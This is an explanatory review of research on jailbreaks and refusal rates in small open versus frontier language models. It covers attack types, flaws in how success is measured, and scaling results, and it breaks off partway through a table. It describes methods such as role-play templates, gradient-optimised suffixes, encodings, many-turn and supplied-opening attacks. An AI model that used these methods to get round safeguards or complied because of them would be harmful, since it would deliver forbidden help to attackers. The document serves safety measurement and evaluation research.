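# Does refusal behavior in small open models predict behavior in frontier systems?

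## What would it mean for a small model to predict a frontier system?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The companies that turn language models into assistants also train them to decline certain requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. A reply that declines the user's request is called a refusal. A model can err by helping with something harmful or by refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers call the second error over-refusal.

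Much of the research on refusal uses small models that anyone can download and run on a single graphics card. The frontier systems that most worry governments are far larger, and their developers keep them on their own servers. Whether findings carry over depends partly on what is being predicted, since tests on a small model can correctly predict which attacks will work best on a frontier system but give a badly wrong estimate of how often they will work.

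### How a model comes to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for policymakers, describes the stages in which developers build an assistant. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another, to improve its predictions. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

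Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and then on people's judgements of which replies are better. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) notes that this stage depends on a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, and that safety behaviour becomes closely tied to the template.

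Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the model what to refuse. It uses the same methods on different examples. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, for instance, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a public training mixture of ordinary instructions and three collections of safety examples, then trained on preferred and rejected replies. Commercial developers add adversarial training, in which they build attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. Bengio and colleagues point out that this method is limited because a developer needs examples of a failure before training against it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

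### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Definitions vary, which matters for comparing models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the leading models, uses the word for prompts that get around refusal training. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, applies it to any technique that gets past a developer's safeguards, including filters outside the model. Only the narrower definition fits a small model running alone on a researcher's machine, because it has no such filters. FAR.AI calls an attack a universal jailbreak only if it is reusable and works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Most studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful, compliant answer, as judged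 by a person or another model.

The most familiar attacks present the request as part of a story, give a pretext for it, or ask the model to adopt a persona that supposedly has no rules. Anyone with a chat window can use them. A related method fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that this method's success rises with the number of examples.

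A search program creates optimised suffixes by appending a string to the request and revising it using the model's gradients, which measure how each change to the input would shift the output. The resulting strings are unintelligible to a human reader, and *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) gives this as a reason for studying how they work. The standard search needs the model's weights, so researchers develop these attacks on open models.

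Encodings disguise the request in a cipher, in Morse code or in a language that is scarce in training data, such as Swahili. A model too weak to decode the request can look safe for that reason alone.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes many-turn attacks, in which an attacker builds up context over several exchanges and gradually steers the model towards disallowed content. An attacker can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations.

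In a supplied-opening attack, the attacker writes the first words of the assistant's answer in a tone of agreement, and the model continues from there. Angell and colleagues take the success of this method as a sign that safety training is shallow. The attacker must be able to write on the assistant's side of the chat template. Anyone running a downloaded model can do this, but a company selling access to its model can prevent it.

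### Why researchers work on small models

The most obvious reason to study small models is cost. Pal (2026), an independent researcher, studied twelve models in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* and ran every one below 8 billion parameters on a graphics card that Google lends for free. (Parameters are a model's weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size.) Pal had to compress these models to fit them on the card, which may slightly alter their refusal behavior.

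Downloaded weights also let a researcher look inside. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026)

 study of supplied openings, examined models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters from within. Providers of commercial models offer outsiders no comparable access.

Experiments are also easier to repeat on a downloaded model, because its file stays the same, while hosted models change and disappear. Pal had to use a newer generation of Google's Gemini because Google had retired all its Gemini 1.5 models by September 2025. Pal also reached most of the larger models through a gateway that could switch the company serving a model between runs. Hosted models can give varying answers even at settings meant to remove randomness.

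The last advantage of small models is that researchers can train many variants. Chang and colleagues started from 75 base models of 1 billion parameters each, which an earlier public project had pretrained on 25 different selections of data with three random seeds per selection. They safety-trained two copies of each base model on the same examples in different orders, which gave them 150 models to compare. Each model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for a total of about 9.6 million replies. Developing a single frontier system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so nobody is likely to repeat the experiment with systems of that kind.

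### Small, large and frontier

A small open model has weights that anyone can download and at most about 10 billion parameters. Several that appear often in research, such as Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, date from 2024. Large open models can also be downloaded, but they have tens of billions to trillions of parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). That is 5,600 times as many as the smallest model in Pal's study has.

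A frontier system is one of the most capable deployed models together with the filters, monitors and account rules around it. In early December 2026, the leading systems run on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra series and Google's Gemini 4 series. Their order varies by ranking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first among proprietary models on an index of benchmark results. *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026) reports that in late November, Gemini 4 models held the top three places in the Arena ranking, which counts users' blind votes, and Fable 5.2 was seventh.

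Open models can be highly capable. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model by Raschka's measure, scored 337, a level that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. A 3-billion-parameter model from 2024 differs from Fable 5.2 in size, age, training and the safeguards around the model. Large open models help separate the effects of these differences, because they are close to the frontier in ability but people can download them and run them without a provider's filters.

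### Four senses of "predict"

A small model might predict the level of a frontier model's behaviour, so that an attack that succeeds 40% of the time on the small model succeeds about 40% of the time on the frontier model. It might predict only the order, either of attacks from strongest to weakest or of models from most to least resistant. Predicting a trend, the way a rate changes with scale or training, takes several small models, whose results a researcher extends to larger sizes. A small model might also predict the mechanism, if refusal arises in the same way in both models, for example through a refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity whose strength tracks whether it refuses.

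In an invented example, a small model complies with 60% of role-play attacks, 30% of encoded requests and 10% of optimised suffixes, while a frontier model complies with 3%, 1% and 0.2%. The small model's results predict the order correctly but overstate the rates by factors of 20, 30 and 50. The order would help a security team decide which attacks to test first, but an official who used the small model's rates to estimate how often the frontier model helps an attacker would get a figure that is far too high. The matching order also would not show that the attacks work for the same reason on both models. Role-play might work on the small model because it loses track of the harmful request inside the story, and on the frontier model because it is good at staying in character.

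Pal's results show that models' ranking can stay nearly the same while their attack success rates change, though the comparison is between two tests of the same models, not between small and large models. Pal gave twelve models plain harmful requests and then the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. The two tests ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. But attack success for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 1.8% to 12.6%.

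The exact ranking of jailbreak attacks is hard to predict even between near-identical models. Chang and colleagues measured how often each of their models failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt. These rates correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, and at 0.811 between models with the same data and safety training but different pretraining seeds. In only 27% of the pairs with different pretraining seeds was the best of 91 attack templates on one model also the best on the other. The broad ranking of attacks held up fairly well, but if a small model does not reliably predict the strongest attack on its own near-copy, it is a poor guide to the strongest attack on a frontier model.

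In the same experiment, pretraining data had a large effect on how often a model broke but little effect on which prompts broke it, which helps explain why models can differ in level but agree on order. The choice of data accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often models broke, although the uncertainty is wide (12% to 70%). Changing the data as well as the seed lowered the prompt-by-prompt correlation only from 0.811 to 0.779.

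### The model is one part of the system

Perfectly predicting a frontier model's refusals would still leave much of the system's behaviour unknown. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, including safety classifiers (separate models that block harmful inputs and outputs). It gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. A small model that exactly predicted the shared model's refusals would give the same forecast for both products, even though they respond differently to the same attack.

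The relation can be written as a product:

P(system gives harmful help) = P(model complies) × P(other safeguards miss it, given that the model complies)

Suppose a frontier model complies with 10% of attacks and the system's other safeguards miss 1% of those. The system then fails on 0.1% of attacks. If the attacks that succeed against the model also hide the exchange from the other safeguards, the failure rate could approach 10%. Tests on a small model can provide evidence about the frontier model's compliance, but not about those safeguards. OpenAI says that it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. To the extent that this works, an attack's success against the model is little evidence that it will also get past the classifiers.

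Outsiders who test a frontier system may not know which model they measured. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers check every request to Fable 5.2 and that a less capable model may answer the ones they block. The Claude apps label such replies, but a tester who saves only the text could attribute another model's refusal to Fable 5.2. Capability scores have the same problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that its figure for Fable 5 describes a deployed system with fallbacks.

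The fairest comparison for a small model is a test of the frontier model with its outer safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports such tests for cybersecurity jailbreaks, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI cautions that these tests of the model alone measure only one layer of protection. Astra may also answer a request from one account and refuse the same request from another, because OpenAI trained it with a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company considers higher risk.

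## Can refusal rates of small and large models be compared?

A frontier model's refusal rate may not be comparable with a small model's, even with the frontier model's outer safeguards switched off. To measure an attack success rate, a tester chooses a set of harmful requests, applies an attack to them, samples one or more replies from the model, and has a judge decide which replies count as harmful help. Each of these steps can affect the results for small and large models differently, creating a gap unrelated to how readily the models refuse.

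Studies that sample several replies usually count a request as a success if any reply to it passes the judge:

attack success rate = requests with at least one successful reply ÷ all requests

The result therefore depends on how many replies the tester collects as well as on the model.

### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a stated threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker may have, and what access and resources they have.

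They argue that a comparison is sound if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. In their medical analogy, a new treatment isn't shown to be better just because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. The second is measurement validity, which means that each test accurately measures the probability it is meant to measure. Testing more requests reduces random error but doesn't help a comparison meet either condition.

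In one of their examples, a paper reported 89% success for its own method on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, against 31% for an optimised suffix attack. The new method generated 392 replies to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while the suffix attack got one reply per request. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent replies will succeed 98% of the time. The two percentages therefore cannot show which method is stronger.

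### The requests

Some test sets contain "harmful" requests that a model has no good reason to refuse. In a set of 160 from a large jailbreak evaluation, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Other requests are impossible to answer, such as one cited in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) that asks for a cancer diagnosis without giving any symptoms.

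When a test set scores refusal as the correct response to harmless requests that contain alarming words, a model loses marks for recognising that they are harmless and answering them. If larger models are better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, these items make them look less safe than they are.

Refusal rates also depend on the mix of topics in the test set. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The 112 requests for copyrighted material had the highest compliance rate of any category, at 45.9%. A model that often complies with copyright requests but refuses most others would look much safer on a test set with no copyright requests.

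Public test sets can also leak into training data. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of refusal, warns that developers may accidentally train on its requests and overfit to them, and proposes a private test set as a remedy. A model trained on the exact requests might refuse them reliably but still answer reworded versions. AdvBench, one of the most common test sets, dates from 2023, so a frontier model from 2026 has had more chance to be trained on it than a small model from 2024. It is unknown how much this leakage raises refusal rates.

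Published attacks raise the same problem. Souly and colleagues found that optimised suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and they suggest that developers may have trained the newer models to resist them.

### Judges that look for refusals and judges that look for help

The simplest judge is a keyword search, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. It therefore counts replies that neither refuse nor help as successes.

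StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues built, scores how useful a reply would be to the attacker:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A language model classifies the reply as a refusal or not. If it is a refusal, "refused" equals 1 and the score is zero. The model also rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, on scales converted to run from 0 to 1. An empty or incoherent reply also scores zero.

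To check the judges, the team collected 1,361 replies and took the median of five people's ratings of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated success by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. Keyword matching also tended to reverse the human ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a rank correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

The choice of judge can change a result almost completely. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into Zulu, Hmong and two other languages and sent them to three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when judged by keywords and 2.7% when judged by a model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. In 31 of 50 final replies, Vicuna-7B, one of the three models, had merely translated the request back into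 English.

An automated judge that scores a reply's content can still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four such judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge. Even when the judges agreed, they were not reliably right.

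This does not necessarily contradict the good results that Souly's team reported, because the samples differ. Schwinn's team labelled only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The audit shows that judges are poor at separating real successes from false alarms, but not that they are unreliable in general.

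The two teams also asked people to judge replies by different standards. Schwinn and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Souly's team asked whether the reply would help an attacker. Small models are more likely to comply but give poor answers, which can count as successful attacks by Schwinn's standard and close to failures by Souly's.

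### How judge error distorts low and high rates

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of refusals and other failures. The rate it reports is then:

observed rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.01 × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives (observed rate − 0.01) ÷ 0.89. Pal used these assumed error rates to test the conclusions of the twelve-model study. The table shows the corrected rates for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models in that study.

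| Model and test | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 72 billion parameters, plain requests | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 72 billion parameters, jailbreak templates | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, plain requests | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, jailbreak templates | 70.8% | 78.4% |

The same judge doubles the lowest success rate and understates the highest. Of 1,000 plain requests to the large model, about 9 succeed. The judge correctly flags 8 of those and wrongly flags 10 of the other 991, so it reports 18 successes. At high rates, few unsuccessful requests are left to flag wrongly, so missed successes outnumber false flags. Plain requests appear to succeed 6.6 times as often on the small model as on the large one, but the corrected ratio is 13.5.

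Nobody has measured these error rates on Pal's replies. If the judge wrongly counted slightly more than 1.8% of failures as successes, those errors alone could account for the large model's observed successes on plain requests.

The judge's error rates may also differ between models. When one person rechecked about 80 replies per model, agreement with the judge was 0.91 for the 72-billion-parameter model and 0.71 for the smallest, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

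A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still produce different failure rates for them when their true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge correctly flags 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of the other responses, so the measured failure rate is 60%. On the second, it flags 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%.

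### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Small models often produce confused replies, which a test can count as either compliance or safe behavior. Under jailbreak templates, Pal found that 31.1% of replies from the smallest Qwen2.5 model were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, against 1.4% for the largest. The judge had counted some of these confused replies as successful jailbreaks. The harshest possible correction subtracts all of them from the successes, which lowers the small model's jailbreak success rate from 70.8% to 39.7% and the large model's from 12.6% to 11.2%. This shrinks the gap between the models from 58 percentage points to about 29, so confusion could explain at most about half of it.

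A model can also look safe because its output is incoherent. Larsen found the lowest compliance at the most random sampling setting, and suggests that the models may have become too incoherent to answer.

Jailbreaks make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues tested 37 of them on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. When the team applied the same jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell in a similar pattern.

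The exam questions suggest a useful control for comparing models of different sizes. Asking harmless questions in the same encoding would show whether a small model failed to answer harmful questions only because it could not decode them.

### One attempt or many

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can draw a refusal once and an answer the next time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen sampled each request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. The judge's verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Some of these changes came from inconsistency in the judge.

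A single reply from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature one. Testers often don't use the same temperature for all the models they compare. Pal, for example, used each local model's default and the provider's chosen setting for each hosted model.

Temperature matters much more when a test allows many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate of a single attempt on Llama 2 stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

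A perfect refusal rate on single attempts can be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and none succeeded on one try. When they sampled 100 replies to each, half of the requests succeeded at least once by StrongREJECT's criteria, and all of them did according to a keyword judge.

False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of miscounting at least one of 100 refusals.

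If an attack has a 1.4% chance of success per attempt and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. This formula is wrong for most real tests because 1.4% is an average over requests of different difficulty. A model may refuse some requests every time and comply with others only sometimes. Repeated attempts mostly succeed again on the easy requests, which have already been counted as successes.

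*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities with two parameters, α and β. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of requests that fail on every attempt shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). With the average fixed at 1.4%, a smaller α means that difficulty varies more. The table shows how much this variation matters.

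| How the 1.4% average arises | Requests that succeed within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1.4% chance | 76% |
| Difficulty varies (α = 0.4) | 46% |
| Difficulty varies widely (α = 0.1) | 24% |
| 1.4% of requests always succeed and the rest never do | 1.4% |

Two models with the same refusal rate on a single attempt can differ greatly under persistent attack. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that randomly altering letters was less effective than a trained suffix generator on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but more effective by the fifteenth.

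Real attempts also depend on one another because an attacker can learn from each failure, which raises the chance of later success, and because a provider can close the attacker's account. Schwinn and colleagues left proprietary models out of their audit partly because sending them harmful material often led to suspensions. Providers can't suspend someone who is running a downloaded model, so testers can easily make far more attempts on small models than on frontier systems.

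### Compressed copies and hosted systems

Researchers often quantize a small model, storing each weight with fewer bits, and compare it with a large model that a provider runs at an unknown precision. Quantization can make a model refuse more or less often. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than the 16-bit original, while a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied slightly more often.

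*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) measured how often five models refused harmful medical requests. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model refused 37.3% of them at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits. Refusal rates at 16 bits ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across the five models. A quantization effect of about seven points could create or hide a modest difference between two models, but it is too small to explain the largest gaps.

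Hosting can also add filters. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of frontier models on biology prompts, counts a reply blocked by a provider's filter as a refusal. For its public safety index, Artificial Analysis ran open models locally without safety classifiers and tested proprietary models through their developers' own services (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). This is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker could get from each, but the resulting gap between open and proprietary models reflects both the models' refusals and the providers' safeguards.

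### Why harmless requests belong in the test

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on harmful ones. Suppose a small and a large model both refuse 90% of harmful requests, but the small model also refuses 50% of similar harmless requests, while the large one refuses only 5%. They have the same attack success rate, but only the large model reliably distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

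To measure over-refusal, researchers write harmless requests that look harmful and count how many the model declines. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones. For *OR-Bench* (2024), a language model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still look suspicious. This takes little effort, but if a rewritten request were still harmful, the benchmark would count a correct refusal as an error.

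Developers also test models on both harmful and harmless requests. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports false refusals as a check on its violation rate, because training a model to refuse more harmful requests can make it refuse more harmless ones. Compression can have a similar effect. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* reports that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied less with harmful requests but also refused more harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. A tester who used only harmful requests would have concluded that compression made the model safer.

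### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

At a minimum, a comparison between a small and a large model needs:

- The same harmful requests, all of them answerable and clearly forbidden, including some that nobody has published.
- The same attack, with a statement of whether both models received identical text or the attacker adapted it to each.
- The same number of attempts, temperature and maximum reply length.
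- The same numerical precision where the tester can control it, and either no outside filters or the same ones.
- The same definition of success, and a judge whose error rates people have checked separately for each model.
- The same harmless requests, both plain and under the attack, with a separate count of incoherent replies.

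## Do larger models resist jailbreaks better than smaller ones?

Larger models usually refuse plain harmful requests more often than smaller models from the same family, and they tend to resist ready-made jailbreak templates better. Their advantage often disappears, and sometimes reverses, against attacks that adapt to the model. Studies of model size seem to contradict each other largely because they used different attacks or compared models that also differed in safety training.

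### An early finding of no effect

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defences in *HarmBench* and concluded that robustness is independent of model size. Within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the larger models were no harder to attack than the smaller ones. The team thought training data and methods mattered more than size.

Earlier papers had used at least nine different test procedures, so the team tested every model under the same conditions. Each model received the same requests and generated up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), always using the most likely next token. The limit matters because reply length alone could change the success rate by up to 30% when a keyword judge scored the replies.

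### A steep fall under fixed templates

Pal later found that model size had a large effect. Each of the twelve models received 400 plain harmful requests, 80 in each of five harm categories, and then the same requests inside published templates.

| Model | Parameters | Success, plain | Success, templates | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 |
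| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 16.8% | 65.2% | 2.23 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 1.91 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 2.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | undisclosed | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.03 |
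| Gemini-2.5-Pro | undisclosed | 1.8% | 9.4% | 1.73 |

The templates raised the success rate by 59 percentage points on the smallest Qwen model and by only 11 on the largest. Percentage points are a poor measure here because the models start from such different rates. Pal therefore also compared changes in log-odds:

shift = ln(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁))

Here p₁ is the success rate on plain requests and p₂ is the rate with templates. On the smallest Qwen model, the odds of success rose from 0.13 to 2.4, a factor of 18, which gives a shift of 2.9 (the natural logarithm of 18). On the largest Qwen model, the odds rose by a factor of about 8, a shift of 2.1. Across all twelve models, the shift was between 1.7 and 2.9. The average shift was slightly larger for small models than for large ones (2.33 against 2.00), but the difference nearly disappears under the judge error rates Pal assumed.

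Small models would be more useful for prediction if templates shifted every model's rate by roughly the same amount. Adding the small models' average shift to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's 1.8% rate on plain requests gives a forecast of about 16% with templates, and the measured rate was 12.6%. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the forecast is 27% and the measured rate was 17.4%. Both forecasts are too high, but much closer than the small Qwen and Llama models' own rates of 51% to 71%. The method still requires the large model's rate on plain requests, and judging errors can easily distort that rate.

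Mixtral and Phi-3.5-mini did not fit the size trend. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 13 billion of 47 billion. Jailbreaks succeeded against it at a rate between those for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek-V3 has the same design and was among the most resistant models, so the design doesn't always make a model weak. Mixtral is also the oldest model in the study, so older safety training could explain its result equally well.

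Phi-3.5-mini had less than half the template success rate of Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size. Pal cautions that this lead depends on how the judge scores confused replies. Subtracting all such replies from the successes shrinks the lead but still leaves Phi at 16.2% and Llama-3.2-3B at 36.4%. Phi was also the only local model that always chose its most likely next token, which may have lowered its success rate.

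The same subtraction leaves the other small models at about 40% on average and the large models at about 16%, so confused replies do not explain the effect of size. A more serious problem is that Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and the large ones on hosting services with their own settings and possibly their own filters. In the Qwen2.5 family, the log-odds of success with templates fell by 0.8 between the two local models and by 2.0 between the 7-billion-parameter local model and the 72-billion-parameter hosted one, so the larger fall comes where the hosting changes. Compression alone is unlikely to account for a drop of 39 percentage points, but settings and filters could have added to it. Pal did not run any one model both ways, which would have helped separate these effects from size.

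### Families in which larger models did worse

DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones by training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate the much larger R1's reasoning. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these smaller models using HarmBench's requests and judge. Optimised suffixes succeeded 33.4% of the time against the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 55.3% against the 32-billion-parameter model. The rise was uneven, with a dip to 35.9% at 14 billion.

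Most other attacks also succeeded more often on the largest model than on the smallest. The success rate rose from 32.8% to 45.0% for requests disguised with ASCII art, and from 35.5% to 51.7% for an attack on the model's written reasoning. However, plain requests succeeded 34% to 42% of the time at every size. These models refused weakly even without an attack, so the results show how attacks scale when there is little safety training to overcome.

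The same study tested four OpenAI models from 2023. GPT-4 Turbo complied with 9.7% of plain requests and 2.6% of requests in human-written templates, compared with 40.0% and 41.2% for the largest distilled model. But prompts that another model refined by searching through many variants succeeded 57.7% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo and 52.8% on the distilled model. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of training.

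*JailBound* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 46 models from 13 families. For each open model, a search program adjusted the numbers that represent a jailbreak prompt inside the model to make compliance more likely, then converted the result back into text. The attacks succeeded most often against mid-sized models, those with 14 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma.

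The team suggests that a model's capacity may affect both how well it follows a complicated attack and how well it recognises harmful intent, but they did not test this. They warn against reading the peaks as evidence of a threshold. The peaks also depend on which sizes the developers released. Among 11 models of 6 to 9 billion parameters, attack success ranged from 50.1% to 74.8%, so models of similar size differed by up to about 25 percentage points.

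### Opposite trends among small models

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 models of 135 million to 5 billion parameters, plus two of 12 and 14 billion for comparison, with plain requests and 11 attacks. Among the small models, size had almost no relation to the average success rate (rank correlation 0.11). Larger models tended to be more vulnerable to two of the attacks, with correlations of 0.44 for templates evolved by a genetic algorithm and 0.50 for a fixed template with an optimised suffix.

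Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam of general ability, were much less likely to comply with plain harmful requests (a correlation of −0.71). However, they were more likely to comply with harmful requests under many-turn attacks (0.54) and the template with an optimised suffix (0.55).

The team's results for Alibaba's Qwen3 family show how much the trend depends on the attack.

| Attack on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 14 billion |
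|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 35.7% | 24.3% | 22.9% | 20.0% |
| Human-written templates | 17.4% | 36.0% | 26.6% | 21.1% |
| Evolved templates | 48.6% | 70.0% | 48.6% | 10.0% |
| Optimised suffix | 51.4% | 74.3% | 70.0% | 67.1% |
| Template with optimised suffix | 41.4% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 95.7% |

Larger Qwen3 models appear safer than smaller ones when tested with plain requests, but less safe when tested with the last attack. The StableLM family shows a similar split. Plain requests succeeded 75.7% and 61.4% of the time on two 1.6-billion-parameter versions, and 18.6% of the time on the 12-billion-parameter version. The template with an optimised suffix succeeded 80.0% and 67.1% of the time on the small versions, and 94.3% of the time on the large one.

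*Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 13 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and three with 7 or 8 billion. It concludes that safety improves with size, and more strongly under jailbreaks than on plain requests. Its results within the Qwen2.5 family do not support this. As size rose from 0.5 to 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the success rate of plain requests fell from 7.9% to 1.3% to 0.8%, but the average success rate of five jailbreaks rose from 34.3% to 41.9% to 50.4%. The success rate of an attack that embeds the request in a layered story rose from 28% to 76%. The overall pattern comes from comparing models from different developers, so it may partly reflect differences in training.

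### Keeping an assistant to its job

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured refusals of harmless requests. They instructed models to act as one of 21 specialised assistants, such as a bank helper, then asked exam questions unrelated to that job. In a disguised version, a Llama model rewrote each question to look relevant to the job. A model should refuse both versions but still answer questions within its role. The table gives the English results for the Qwen3 family, without step-by-step reasoning.

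| Parameters | In-scope questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 73.8% | 36.7% | 2.2% |
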